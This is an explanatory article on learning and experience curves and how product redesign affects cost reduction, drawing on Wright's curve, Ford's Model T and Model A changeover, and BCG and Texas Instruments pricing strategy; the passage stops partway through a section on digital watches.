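# Tradeoff between design change and learning-curve cost reduction

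## How production costs fall with experience, and what a design change does

As a factory makes more units of the same product, the labour and cost required for each new unit usually fall. This pattern is called the learning curve. Aircraft companies have long used it to set prices, plan their workforces and negotiate contracts.

According to an old argument in production management, a product's cost keeps falling only while its design stays the same. After a redesign, some of the practice that lowered the cost no longer applies. If that is right, a company that improves its product quickly will reduce its costs more slowly. How much more slowly depends on the share of past experience that still helps after the design changes, which is hard to observe.

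### Wright's curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of building an airplane against its place in the production sequence. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright apparently had in mind the mass production of cars and the dream of a family airplane. His data were limited to fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another. The costs dropped steeply and then flattened on ordinary graph paper, but they lay close to a straight line on logarithmic paper, where equal distances stand for equal ratios.

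A straight line on that paper means that every doubling of output cuts the cost by the same percentage. As a formula:

unit cost = a × Q^(−b)

The cost of the Qth unit is aQ^(−b), where a is the cost of the first unit, Q is cumulative output (all units made so far), and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies unit cost by 2^(−b), whatever the value of Q. This factor is called the progress ratio. With b = 0.322 the progress ratio is 0.80, which gives an "80% curve". If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. In *Profit from the Learning Curve*, Hirschmann (1964) reported that progress ratios of about 80% were regularly found for fighters, bombers and transport planes, and that the tenth plane took less than half the labour of the first.

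Each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by the same percentage, but the absolute savings shrink quickly. On an 80% curve, if the first unit costs 100, the second costs 20 less. The next reduction of about 2 after unit 1,000 takes another thousand units. Late in a production run, starting again would therefore raise a factory's unit cost by much more than continuing could lower it.

The formula can also be read as giving the average cost of all units so far, a version that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) associates with Wright in *Cumulative Average Formulation*. The cost of the latest unit is more useful for studying design changes, because an average smooths out the jump in cost that a change produces.

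The progress ratio can differ from 80%. Hirschmann tied it to the share of handwork in direct labour. The ratio was about 80% when three-quarters of the labour was assembly and the rest machine work, 85% when the two were equal, and 90% when three-quarters was machine work. *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011) cites a survey of more than 100 studies in which progress ratios ranged from 55% to 108%. A ratio above 100% means that cost rose as output accumulated.

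### What a factory learns

Wright's list of reasons why cost falls with experience, as Mishina quotes it, begins with workers getting quicker at their jobs. It also includes "less changes to disconcert the workman", machine set-up time spread over more airplanes, and the use of less skilled labour as tooling and standard procedures come in. The item about changes suggests that some of the drop in a learning curve may come from changes becoming rarer as a production run goes on.

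Later lists of where learning comes from are broader. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2024) cites a 1960s definition from the aircraft maker Northrop, which describes the learning curve as the rate at which management finds and solves problems with design, methods, part shortages, inspection and shop training. GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production* divides the learning that a factory can lose into five categories: workers, supervisors, continuity of the production line, methods and tools.

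Brent Johnstone, who estimates production costs for the F-35 fighter at Lockheed Martin, cites a 1981 estimate in *Trouble With the Curve* (2025) that operators' own learning accounts for only 22% of the learning-curve improvement. Better tooling accounts for 34%, and engineering changes to assist production for 23%. This is a single old estimate, so the exact shares deserve little trust. But if it is roughly right, it complicates the case for a fixed design, because part of the improvement comes from engineers changing the product to make it easier to build.

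The curve may also not measure learning at all. Cumulative output is the sum of each month's output, so experience and scale rise together while a factory is speeding up, and Mishina points out that statistics alone can rarely separate them. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, argues that only one of Wright's explanations is unambiguously organizational learning, while the others would also fit economies of scale. The distinction matters when a design changes. If a cockpit door is redesigned, the factory keeps its discount on aluminium as long as it still buys in bulk, but a fitter's skill at hanging the old door may not carry over to the new one.

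### Learning curves and experience curves

In the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) extended the idea from labour to the whole cost of a product. Henderson, in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, dates the name "experience curve" to 1966 and explains that BCG chose it to distinguish overall cost behaviour from the learning curve, which applied only to direct labour. BCG estimated that costs typically fall 20 to 30% in real terms each time accumulated volume doubles. Montgomery and Day (1983), in *Diagnosing the Experience Curve*, attribute the effect to a combination of learning, scale and production technology. An experience curve is therefore the fall in the total cost or price of a whole product line as output accumulates, including any contribution from redesign, scale and investment.

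Writers have long used "learning curve" and "experience curve" interchangeably. Hirschmann listed "experience curve" as one of eight synonyms for the learning curve two years before BCG adopted the term. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, treats "learning curve", "experience curve" and "Wright's Law" as one idea, and illustrates it with a 20% fall in the cost of solar panels for each doubling of the number installed. That example covers many models from many plants, whereas Wright's conjecture, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer state it, concerned a given model of airplane in a given plant.

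One of Hirschmann's own examples is the fluid catalytic cracking unit, which oil refineries use to break heavy oil into lighter products. By 1955 engineers could match the capacity of the original 1942 unit with a third of the steel and a third of the investment. Hirschmann plotted the two costs against the total cracking capacity the industry had built by each date, and the line between them had a slope of about 80%, the same as for airplanes. Any two points can be joined by a straight line, so the match is weak evidence for a law. He attributed most of the saving to design changes that came from better knowledge of what to build, and much less of it to better ways of building.

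An 80% slope can therefore come from repeating a design or from replacing it. In an industry with frequent redesigns, the experience curve shows only the net result after gains from better designs have offset any lost learning, so it can fall even if each redesign loses some learning. A manager also can't use that curve to predict what would happen to costs if the company kept its present design and made more of it. Much of the dispute over design change comes from using a curve for one of these cases to answer a question about the other.

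### The argument for leaving the design alone

Learning comes from repetition, and a design change ends the repetition for every part, tool and task it affects. A company that wants to improve a product quickly therefore has to accept slower cost reduction, and vice versa. William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne made this argument in 1974 in *Limits of the learning curve*, with Ford's Model T as their main example.

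Wright warned from the start that the curve rests on the assumption of "no major changes" during construction, as quoted in *The Impact of Learning Curve Model Selection and Criteria for Cost Estimation* (Honious, Johnson and colleagues, 2016). He also acknowledged that changes were more or less inherent in a field moving as fast as aviation.

By the 1960s people in the aircraft industry took the effect for granted. Hirschmann wrote that when a company changed a model partway through a contract, labour per plane rose, then fell quickly back towards the old curve once the workers were used to the changes. The industry called the resulting bump in the curve a "scallop". A halt in production or a move to a new building could also cause one. With an entirely new model the curve "essentially starts again", and labour returned to what the first plane of the previous type had needed, if the two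 types were similar.

Hirschmann also describes an airframe plant where costs had stopped falling. The managers blamed the many changes that the government required, but the plant's own engineers were adding further changes to each required one. They reasoned that production would be interrupted anyway and the extras would cost almost nothing. The general manager moved 15% of the design and tool engineers to another contract. After 30 days the extras were down to four for every government change, and costs began to fall. After two more such transfers, the extras dropped to about two and a half, and costs resumed their expected path.

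The anecdote supports the argument well, but it comes from an unnamed plant and includes no cost figures. It also offers some evidence against the argument, because the plant was still making two or three optional changes for every compulsory one when costs returned to their expected path. Costs can evidently keep falling with experience despite a fair amount of redesign, so it is useful to ask how much of that experience a particular change makes obsolete.

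### Carry-over

Carry-over, c, is the share of accumulated experience that still lowers cost after a design change, from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all kept). If the old and new designs are equally hard to build, a factory that has made Q units works after the change as though it had made only c × Q, and the next unit costs about a × (cQ)^(−b).

Cost estimators in the aircraft industry instead measure "setback", the percentage of past units that no longer count, so a 90% setback is a carry-over of 0.1. Johnstone describes an old rule of thumb, probably from the days of hand-plotted charts, that moves the factory back one division on the logarithmic scale. A change at unit 1,000 puts it back at unit 100, so a tenth again carries over. The learning-curve writer Charles Teplitz is stricter and restarts the altered portion of the work at unit 1.

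Johnstone thinks this is too pessimistic, and says that past cost records rarely show a full reset. Suppose a change moves a bundle of wiring from one side of an equipment bay to the other. The worker has to learn the new location, but still knows how to route the bundle through a hole, fit the clamps and make the connections, and the tools may be the same. Some experience also seems to carry over through much larger changes. Benkard (1999), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that some, but not all, of an aircraft maker's experience transfers from one generation of an aircraft to the next.

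In a hypothetical example, a product on an 80% learning curve costs 100 for the first unit and 100 × 1,000^(−0.322), or 10.8, for the thousandth. The maker then changes the design.

If half the experience carries over, the factory is back at unit 500, and the next unit costs 100 × 500^(−0.322), or 13.5. If a tenth carries over, the factory is back at unit 100, and the next unit costs 22.7. If nothing carries over, the next unit costs 100, the same as the first.

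Companies often redesign a product partly to make it cheaper. Suppose the new design costs a fixed percentage less than the old one at equal experience, so its hundredth unit is that much cheaper than the old design's hundredth. The change pays at once only if this saving brings the cost of the first redesigned unit below 10.8. If that unit would otherwise cost 13.5, the saving must be more than 1 − 10.8/13.5, or 20%. It must be more than 52% if the unit would otherwise cost 22.7, and more than 89% if it would otherwise cost 100.

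| Share of experience carried over | Factory works as if at unit | Cost of the next unit without any saving | Saving needed to pay at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10.8 | any |
| Half | 500 | 13.5 | more than 20% |
| A tenth | 100 | 22.7 | more than 52% |
| None | 1 | 100 | more than 89% |

If any fraction c of the factory's experience carries over to the new design, the required saving is 1 − c^b. This depends on the slope of the learning curve, which sets b, but not on how many units the factory has made. On a 90% curve, losing half the experience requires a saving of only 10%.

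Losing half the experience loses much less than half the savings, because the early units brought most of them. The factory in the example had cut its cost by 89.2 since the first unit, and the change raises it by 2.7, about 3% of that saving. Johnstone warns estimators against confusing units lost with savings lost.

Requiring a new design to cut costs immediately is also a strict test, since a maker can accept higher costs for a while in exchange for lower costs later. Suppose the new design saves 20% and only a tenth of the experience carries over. The first redesigned unit costs 18.2, far above the old design's 10.8. But the cost falls quickly, because a factory with only 100 units of useful experience doubles it by building 100 more, while the old design needed another 1,000. After 800 units, the new design costs no more per unit than the old one would have by then, and after about 2,900,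 the savings have made up for the earlier extra cost. The redesign is therefore worthwhile if the maker still has 10,000 units to build, but not if it has only 1,000.

Factories seem to relearn quickly after a design change. Honious and colleagues analysed labour hours for three military aircraft programmes and found that the slope was always steeper after a design change than before, as expected if the change moves a factory back to an earlier point on its learning curve. In the programme they followed most closely, the change came in at unit 72 and the old rate of learning returned 19 units later, though the hours per plane may not have returned to the old curve by then. Estimators disagree about whether they ever do. According to Johnstone, the common method keeps hours for the new design slightly above the old curve permanently, while a rival method has them rejoin the curve after a set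 number of units, perhaps 40 for a small change and 200 for an extensive one.

Most design changes affect only part of a product. Johnstone gives a hypothetical example in which a change to an aircraft's equipment bay leaves 70% of the work unchanged. Before accounting for lost learning, the new bay takes 60 hours to build, the same as the old one. Johnstone then assumes that only a quarter of the experience carries over to the added and altered tasks. Over the next 300 aircraft, the new bay averages 58 hours, while the old design would have averaged 51. Comparing the two designs without accounting for lost learning would miss these extra hours.

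These calculations all assume one change followed by a long run of the new design. An AI that designed much faster than human engineers could produce a better version every week, long before the factory had finished learning to build the previous one. The factory might then lose the savings from repeated production, or enough experience might carry over between versions to keep its costs falling.

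## Ford's Model T, 1908 to 1927

The Ford Motor Company stayed with one model for most of two decades. It put the Model T on sale in October 1908, soon gave up its other cars, and made about 15 million Model Ts before ending production in May 1927. The price fell for most of those years. Buyers eventually moved to more comfortable cars, and Ford had to shut its factories to prepare a replacement.

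Abernathy and Wayne centred their 1974 article on this history and concluded that the methods that lower a product's cost also make it harder to change. The Model T is good evidence for that conclusion, but much weaker evidence that a design change destroys what a factory has learned.

### The falling price

Abernathy and Wayne plotted the Model T's average list price from 1909 to 1923 against cumulative output. Adjusted for inflation to 1958 dollars, the price fell from about $3,000 to under $900. The points lay close to an 85% curve, on which a fall that large takes seven or eight doublings of cumulative output. *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T* (Potter, 2025) gives unadjusted prices: $850 at launch, $600 for the touring car by 1913 and $360 by 1916.

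According to Abernathy and Wayne, Ford achieved this deliberately, by building new plants, dividing the work into smaller tasks, and moving the cars past the workers on a line. It also integrated backward, making parts and materials it had previously bought. It cut throughput time, the time materials spend in the factory before leaving as a finished car, from 21 days to 14 and then to 4. At the same rate of output, cutting throughput time from 21 days to 4 reduces the money tied up in unfinished cars by more than 80%.

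These measures reinforced one another. Large sales made it worthwhile to buy machines that did only one job, such as painting wheels or drilling the holes in a cylinder block. The machines lowered costs, Ford cut the price, and the extra sales paid for more machines. Potter quotes an estimate of the savings from removing a single forged bracket. If each bracket took a minute to fit, Ford saved more than 3,300 hours of work a year at 200,000 cars a year, plus the metal and the screws.

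With savings on that scale, Ford could afford to experiment. It replaced some machines when they were only a month old. In 1916, after repeated failures, it threw out a $180,000 piston-making machine and went back to simple lathes.

The moving assembly line came out of the same experiments. In April 1913 Ford tried it on the flywheel magneto, the part that generated current for the spark plugs. One worker had needed about 20 minutes to assemble a magneto. The line cut this to just over 13 minutes of work, and to 5 within a year. In August Ford began on the chassis, which took 12.5 hours to assemble. The first attempt used a rope and a hand crank and halved the time. Months of adjustments brought it down to 93 minutes by April 1914. *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops*, an article from The Henry Ford, a museum in Dearborn, Michigan, describes how chains replaced sliding the work along and let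 managers set the pace.

### How the factory became hard to change

Each of these improvements made Ford more dependent on the car it was already making. Abernathy and Wayne cite the growing number of specialised machines and the rising value of plant and equipment per dollar of sales. Over the same years, Ford cut its salaried staff, which included engineers and managers. The company therefore had more money invested in making the existing car and fewer people who could design another.

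Automobile and American Life (2010) reports that nearly 75% of jobs were classed as skilled in 1910, but only 5 to 10% were by 1924. Machines had taken over much of the skilled work. When the shape of a part changes, a skilled machinist can adjust the settings on a general-purpose lathe, but a machine that can drill only one engine block has to be rebuilt or replaced.

Abernathy and Wayne also argue that innovations in the product and in the process came to depend on each other. Ford made the Model T's crankcase, for example, from stamped steel, which was cheaper than the usual casting, but its engineers needed 11 months to work out how. The method required dedicated presses that were economical only at very large output. A different crankcase would have needed new dies (the shaped tools that form the metal) and perhaps new presses.

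The paint may be another example. The early cars came in grey, red and green, and black became standard only in 1914. *Unplanned Obsolescence*, in Invention & Technology, says Ford switched because only black enamel dried fast enough for the new production system, but Alizon, Shooter and Simpson (2008) write in *Henry Ford and the Model T* that nobody knows the exact reason.

*The Evolution of Technology*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, defines an innovation as radical if the existing production process cannot make it effectively, and incremental if it can. The novelty of the idea doesn't matter, so a design that engineers have known for decades can still be radical for a particular factory. A factory can therefore turn small changes into radical ones by specialising its machines. For example, moving a bolt hole is easy for a worker with a hand-guided drill, but not for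 a machine that drills every hole in the engine block at once.

### Closed cars and the end of the Model T

By the 1920s, buyers increasingly wanted closed cars, with a solid roof and glass windows. According to *The Evolution of Technology*, people had come to expect roominess, comfort and a smooth ride from a car, rather than just basic transport. General Motors (GM) responded with regular model changes and a range of cars at different prices. *Automobile and American Life* (2014) dates the recovery of GM's cheapest make, Chevrolet, from 1922, when GM put former Ford employee William Knudsen in charge of Chevrolet's production.

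Ford fitted closed bodies to a chassis designed for light, open cars. Abernathy and Wayne emphasise that this added weight without a better engine to pull it. Figures in *Unplanned Obsolescence* show that the bare chassis grew from 900 pounds in 1909 to 1,272 in 1927, mostly because of heavier steels. The engine's output meanwhile fell from 22 horsepower to 20, because Ford lowered its compression in 1917 to cope with poorer petrol. Power per pound of chassis therefore fell by about a third, even before counting the heavier body.

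The heavier, better-equipped car cost more to make, but competition kept Ford from raising the price, so Ford's margins shrank. Ford restyled the car, offered electric starters and brought back a choice of colours. According to Google Arts & Culture, the car still could not compete with Chevrolets and Dodges that had heaters and a more comfortable ride.

Building more Model Ts could not have lowered the price much by then. Engine serial numbers had reached about 11 million at the start of 1925, according to *1925 Ford Model T*, part of a year-by-year guide to the car. On an 85% curve, going from 11 million to 15 million cars lowers the price by only 7%. Ford was protecting a source of savings that had nearly run out, while its customers were willing to pay more for a different kind of car.

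In May 1927 Ford stopped making the Model T. Abernathy and Wayne report that the changeover to the Model A took nearly a year and cost $200 million. Ford replaced 15,000 machine tools, rebuilt another 25,000, and laid off 60,000 workers in Detroit.

Abernathy and Wayne concluded from this that product innovation is "the enemy of cost efficiency". In a passage that AcaWiki quotes, they said that a company that single-mindedly pursues the lowest cost ends up with "a reduced ability to make innovative changes". They warned companies against pursuing low cost without noticing this loss, but did not advise them to stop innovating.

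Abernathy extended the argument to the whole car industry in *The Productivity Dilemma* (1978). A new industry starts with many competing designs, flexible equipment and skilled workers. Once most buyers settle on one kind of product, makers compete on cost and invest in specialised equipment to lower it. Productivity rises, but major innovations become rarer because each would make so much of that equipment useless. The dilemma is that efficient production and rapid innovation are favoured by different conditions.

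### What Ford froze and what it changed

Ford made small changes to the Model T throughout its 19 years of production, so the car is not a clean example of learning under a fixed design. The Henry Ford's *1917 Ford Model T Touring Car* describes a car with no major design changes but "numerous small modifications", such as imitation leather in 1913, electric headlamps in 1915 and a sleeker radiator and hood in 1917. *Unplanned Obsolescence* quotes the Model T specialist Les Henry as warning that no generalisation about the car was safe, because Ford was constantly making minute changes. Even cars from the same year differed from one another.

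Most large changes were to the body. Ford offered eleven main body types over the car's life, replaced wooden panels with sheet steel by 1911, and altered the styling so much that the 1917 car looked essentially different from the 1914 one. All these bodies sat on a common underbody, which included the engine, transmission, suspension and steering. Alizon and colleagues describe this as an early product platform, a shared base on which a maker builds several products. Ford deliberately kept the connections between the two parts the same, so a new body did not require a new chassis.

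Ford kept the Model T's basic mechanical layout unchanged, including its magneto ignition, transmission brake, and pedal-operated two-speed planetary transmission. *Unplanned Obsolescence* judges that these features were obsolete, or about to become so, when the car first went on sale. Electric starting did not become standard on all Model Ts until 1926, ten years after almost every other American car had it.

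The engine's early history suggests that the factory's equipment was a major reason for this freeze. The first 2,500 or so cars had a water pump. In 1909 Ford removed it and let the water circulate by its own heat, which also meant a shorter engine block and crankshaft and a lower cylinder head. This was a substantial redesign of the car's most complicated part, but Ford was then building the car at its Piquette Avenue plant with mostly general-purpose machinery. According to *Unplanned Obsolescence*, fundamental changes became extremely difficult after Ford brought in mass production at its Highland Park plant in 1913 and 1914.

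Henry Ford's own opinions, as well as the expense of changing the equipment, delayed the Model T's replacement. He called the car "the acme of motor car perfection" in January 1913, before the assembly line existed, and he resisted replacing it for years after its sales began to slip. A different owner with the same machines might have introduced a new model in 1923.

Keeping some parts unchanged even raised Ford's costs. The planetary transmission was more complex and more expensive to build than the sliding-gear type that rival carmakers used, and by 1913 Ford was the only American company still using it. Ford also never adopted the stamped steel disc wheels that the Budd company had developed by 1913, although they were much cheaper than wooden wheels and worked better.

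However, many of the changes Ford did make lowered the cost. Potter describes a car that Ford "continuously redesigned to reduce costs". Engineers simplified the axle housing when the original proved hard to make, replaced brass lamps and carburettors with iron and steel ones, used fewer fasteners, and combined parts to eliminate expensive forgings. Alizon and colleagues list four main reasons for altering the car: faster production, lower cost, a limited concern for customer appeal, and differences between suppliers.

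Abernathy and Wayne's slogan that product innovation is the enemy of cost efficiency therefore applies at Ford only to changes that would have made expensive machinery useless. Changes that suited the existing machinery, or made a part easier to produce, helped lower the price.

### What the price curve measures

The 85% curve describes prices, which include a profit margin that the seller can raise or lower. Ford may have cut its prices ahead of its costs to win more buyers, or it may have cut them closely in step with its costs. The list prices alone don't show which. They also reflect what Ford paid for steel and other materials.

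Evidence on labour shows that the fall was at least partly real. Williams, Haslam and Williams (2006) calculate in *Ford V Fordism* that Ford cut the labour hours per Model T by two-thirds between 1909 and 1919. Over that period Ford also took over work from suppliers, which should have added hours, so the improvement on comparable work was probably larger. Ford credits the reorganisation around the assembly line with cutting labour costs per vehicle by more than half.

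It is still unclear why the hours fell, because Ford's scale grew along with its experience. Sales rose from 78,000 cars in 1911 to 248,000 in 1913, while Ford added special-purpose machines and bought materials in greater bulk.

The assembly line shows that crediting such savings to experience alone can be misleading. On an 85% learning curve, Ford would have needed nearly thirteen doublings of cumulative output, an increase of more than 7,000 times, to cut chassis assembly from 12.5 hours to 93 minutes. Ford made the cut in eight months, during which its cumulative output cannot have doubled even once, since it had already sold more than 250,000 Model Ts by the end of 1912. Its engineers achieved the saving by reorganising the work and then improving the new arrangement through trials.

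Experience may still have contributed indirectly. Years of making the same magneto probably helped engineers see how to divide the job, and a stable design gave them time to perfect the line. But this differs from workers getting faster with practice, and a redesign threatens it less, because engineers could still have applied the idea of moving the work past the workers to a new magneto.

The Model T's price curve is therefore an experience curve, and it cannot show how much Ford would have lost by changing the car more.

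### Lost learning or rigid equipment

The changeover to the Model A seems to be a more direct test, because Ford replaced almost everything at once. According to Ford, the new car used no parts from the old one. If experience depends on a fixed design, the company should have lost that experience in the changeover.

Accounts of the shutdown's length range from three months (a page from Ford) to six (The Henry Ford's *Ford Model A Tudor on Assembly Line, Ford Rouge Plant*) to nine (*The Evolution of Technology*). Ford built its last regular Model Ts in late May 1927 and its first Model A on 20 October, just under five months later. Full production took much longer. In March 1928 Ford was still building only 1,200 to 1,500 cars a day, compared with an average of about 5,000 per working day in 1923, when it built 1.5 million. Abernathy and Wayne's "nearly a year" is therefore a reasonable estimate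 of the disruption, but too long for the period when Ford made no cars.

The figures for machinery conflict as well. *The Evolution of Technology* counts 4,500 new machines, compared with Abernathy and Wayne's 15,000, and adds that Ford rebuilt more than half of its machine tools. The chapter misdates the changeover to 1925, so its other details may also be wrong. WardsAuto gives a range of estimates for the cost, from $100 million to $250 million, including moving production from Highland Park to a huge new complex on the River Rouge.

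That move makes the episode much harder to interpret. Ford changed its car and its main assembly site together, and some of the delay and expense came from the new site. The company had also prepared badly. Mac's Motor City Garage's *December 2, 1927* reports that Henry Ford halted Model T production before his engineers had developed a successor. His leading engineer, Eugene Farkas, had been working on an unsuccessful experimental eight-cylinder engine. Mac's Motor City Garage's *Edsel and Henry Ford Unveil the 1928 Model A* adds that Ford designed and tooled the new car while its factories stood idle. A company that had finished the design first would have had a much shorter shutdown, regardless of how much learning it lost.

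According to *The Evolution of Technology*, the conversion greatly changed the engine and component plants but had little effect on the assembly plants. The engine plants had the most specialised equipment, while assembly still relied heavily on people and simple tools. This suggests that rigid machinery caused most of the trouble, because if the main problem had been workers losing their practice, the assembly plants should have suffered at least as much. The evidence is incomplete, though, because it covers the equipment Ford replaced, not the hours assemblers needed for the first Model As.

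Much of Ford's experience probably carried over to the Model A, even though the Model T's parts did not. The new car still had a four-cylinder engine, and Ford still built it from interchangeable parts on moving lines. Henry Ford wanted more forged parts and fewer stamped ones, but his engineers talked him out of it because the change would have raised the price too much. They were applying what the company had learned from years of stamping parts for the Model T.

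Once Ford had the new equipment working, output recovered quickly. The company took more than fifteen months to sell the first million Model As and less than six months to sell the second million. The cheapest Model A, a roadster, cost $385, compared with $260 for the last Model T runabout. The Model A was a better car, and Ford may have accepted a low profit to win back customers, so the price increase doesn't measure how much learning was lost. Still, Ford sold a completely new car for less than half the 1908 price of the first Model T runabout, even before adjusting for inflation.

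Ford made about 4.9 million Model As by 1932, so if the changeover cost $200 million, it added about $41 per car, or 11% of the price of the cheapest one. That is a heavy charge, and the same total would have been ruinous for a model that sold only 100,000. But it is a fixed cost of new equipment, and a company can reduce it by buying equipment that is easier to adapt.

SKMurphy's *From the American System to Mass Production 1800-1932 by David Hounshell* (2024), a summary of Hounshell's history of American manufacturing, reports that Ford arranged its plants around the Model T, while GM relied more on general-purpose machines and spaced them farther apart so that it could upgrade or replace them when the model changed. Michel Baudin's blog (2014) credits Knudsen with this "flexible mass production" at Chevrolet, and calls Ford's dedicated machinery both the strength and the weakness of its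 system. GM also shared parts between its brands, so it could keep making some components in large numbers while its car designs changed.

Chevrolet was outselling Ford by 1927, but the comparison is unfair because Ford's factories were closed for much of that year. Styling and a wider choice of cars also contributed to Chevrolet's success. Even so, GM showed that a maker could change its cars regularly and still sell them cheaply. It gave up some of the efficiency of single-purpose machines in return for cheaper design changes.

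In a review reproduced by Plunkett Lake Press, Walter Powell describes Hounshell's history, *From the American System to Mass Production 1800-1932*, as culminating "in the cul-de-sac of Fordism". Williams and colleagues reject part of this picture, arguing that Highland Park between 1909 and 1919 was not an inflexible factory making a standardised product. The two views are compatible if they describe different kinds of flexibility. Ford's managers constantly rearranged the plant to make the same basic car more cheaply, but this did not prepare the plant to make a different car.

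Measuring how much learning Ford lost in switching to the Model A would require the labour hours for the last Model Ts and for successive batches of Model As, adjusted for the amount of work in each car. The figures people usually quote cover machines, money, months and layoffs. They show that rigid equipment and poor planning can make a design change extremely expensive, but not whether a tenth, half or more of the earlier experience carried over.

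Ford had probably also lost experience in introducing new models before the changeover began. In the years before 1908 it had brought out a series of models, which gave its engineers regular practice in designing a car and getting it into production. By 1927 the company had not launched an all-new car for 19 years, while GM was practising on a smaller scale every year. Some of Ford's delay may have come from having forgotten how to make such a change. If so, more frequent redesigns would have made each one cheaper.

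## Companies that built strategy on the experience curve

Ford cut prices to win volume decades before anyone had a general theory of why this should be profitable. BCG supplied the theory in the late 1960s and sold it to companies in many industries. One client, the electronics company Texas Instruments (TI), applied it to chips, calculators, watches and home computers. Results varied greatly by product, and design changes explain only some of the failures.

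### From a cost study to a strategy

BCG traces the theory to a 1966 cost analysis for a semiconductor manufacturer. StrategyU's *The experience curve*, which draws on Walter Kiechel's history of strategy consulting, names the client as General Instrument, which was struggling to match competitors' prices for television components.

Bruce Henderson, BCG's founder, later described a study of television components in which one factory made parts for both black-and-white and colour sets. The workers and processes were the same, yet the costs of the two kinds of part were falling at very different rates. Henderson thought that progress down a cost curve might explain this. The main evidence came from semiconductors. When BCG compared prices with the industry's accumulated volume, it found that some prices fell steadily, by about 25% each time accumulated volume doubled, while others stayed flat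 for years and then dropped steeply.

The television parts are also relevant to redesign. If everything the factory had learned from black-and-white parts had carried over to colour parts, the two should have been about equally far down the curve, and their costs should have fallen at similar rates. The difference in rates suggests that much of the experience was specific to the part rather than the factory, although Henderson gave no figures.

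BCG built its strategy on the claim that total costs fall 20 to 30% each time cumulative output doubles. The company that sells the most gains experience fastest, so it should end up with the lowest costs. By this reasoning, a company should try to win a large share of the market early, while its cumulative output is still doubling quickly. In 1968 BCG advised companies to price a new product as low as necessary to win most of its market, or else probably not to offer it.

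The price also has to keep falling. In *The Experience Curve—Reviewed V. Price Stability*, a 1974 essay in BCG's *Perspectives* series, Henderson argued that a leader who holds its price steady while its costs fall attracts newcomers, who can profit at that price despite their high starting costs. If they grow faster than the leader, their costs fall faster, and eventually they can undercut it.

*Competition and Business Strategy in Historical Perspective* (Ghemawat, 2002) describes how BCG turned this reasoning into the growth-share matrix, which sorts a company's businesses by market growth and market share. The company uses cash from mature businesses with a large share, the "cash cows", to fund those that might dominate growing markets. Henderson reportedly described BCG's business as selling "powerful oversimplifications". By 1979, 45% of the Fortune 500 industrial companies had adopted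 some form of portfolio planning.

### Why the strategy favours a standard product

A market leader's cost advantage depends on how much more experience it has than its rivals. On an 80% curve, a company that has built three times as many units as its nearest rival has costs about 30% lower. If the leader then switches to a new design that is equally hard to build, and a third of its experience carries over, it loses its whole advantage over a rival that keeps the old design. If only a tenth carries over, the leader's next unit costs 47% more than the rival's.

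Low early prices make a redesign even riskier. Suppose the first unit of a product costs 100 to make, and the maker sells every unit for 20. On an 80% curve, it loses money on each unit until about the 150th and needs to sell about 480 to recover the early losses. If a new design replaces the product after 300 units, the maker will have lost about 970 in total. It has to hope that the experience it gained will also help with the new product.

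A rival can cause the same loss by introducing a design that customers prefer. Most of the leader's accumulated output then gives it little cost advantage, and the leader has more to lose than anyone else. StrategyU quotes the Harvard economist Michael Porter's warning that a new technology can create "an entirely new experience curve", which the old leader may be badly placed to join.

BCG advised its clients to buy market share early without telling them to freeze their designs. According to Ghemawat, Henderson wrote that the experience curve followed costs "through technological displacement and product evolution". But the advice assumes that a leader keeps its advantage through redesigns, which is true only if most of its experience carries over.

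### Texas Instruments: chips and calculators

TI first used the strategy for semiconductors. Morris Chang, who ran its integrated-circuit business and later founded the chip maker TSMC, recalled that TI worked out "learning curve pricing" with BCG in the late 1960s. TI cut its prices every quarter, even when customers were not asking for lower prices. Stanford Engineering's *Morris Chang* describes this as giving up early profits to gain market share and later profits. Chang called the strategy very successful, and in 1981 TI was still the world's leading chip producer.

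Calculators gave TI a way to sell more chips. BCG consultants drew experience curves for fifty activities in semiconductor production. George Bennett, who managed the project, told Kiechel that selling two or three million ten-dollar calculators a year would greatly reduce the cost of the semiconductors TI used in missiles. Under this plan, the calculator's design could change as long as it used the same kinds of component as TI's other products.

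Calculator prices fell from $150 to under $10 in four years, according to StrategyU. Texas Instruments (TI) took 33% of American unit sales. Bowmar, an early leader that bought its chips from TI and others, took 12%. When growth slowed in 1974, Bowmar matched TI's prices, lost about $20 million on sales of about $80 million, and filed for bankruptcy protection in early 1975.

If the two companies had held those shares from the start, TI's calculators would have cost about 28% less than Bowmar's on an 80% curve. But Bowmar had been the largest seller for a few years, so the gap in accumulated output was probably smaller than the gap in shares. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* gives the simpler explanation that Bowmar couldn't get enough of the newest calculator chips, some of which TI made, and so couldn't cut its costs far enough.

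That explanation implies that calculators became cheaper partly because makers kept redesigning them around better chips. Repeating one design could hardly have cut the cost from $150 to $10, because on an 80% curve that takes about twelve doublings of cumulative output, or an increase of about 4,500 times. Some of the drop in price also came out of profits, since prices fell faster than costs during the shakeout.

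TI's lead in calculators did not last. Time's *Products fizzle and profits plummet at Texas Instruments* reports that by 1981 Hewlett-Packard was taking the expensive end of the market, while Japanese companies had cornered the cheap models. Hewlett-Packard fits the argument about design change well, because it competed through more advanced products rather than lower prices. But the Japanese companies were beating TI with a strategy much closer to its own.

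### Digital watches

In January 1976 TI announced a digital watch for $19.95, a price that retailers had not expected until 1978. CNN Money's *1976* describes the watch as an overnight craze. TI later sold a watch for $9.95. According to facele.eu, an online museum of TI products, the cheaper watch brought in more revenue but no profit. TI left the business in 1981.

The $9.95 watch had a light-emitting diode (LED) display, which used a lot of power. The Computer History Museum's *1974* says that batteries lasted far longer with the liquid crystal displays (LCDs) that Microma and Seiko introduced in 1972 and 1973. A company that had spent years making LED watches cheaper would have found much of that work useless once buyers wanted LCDs.

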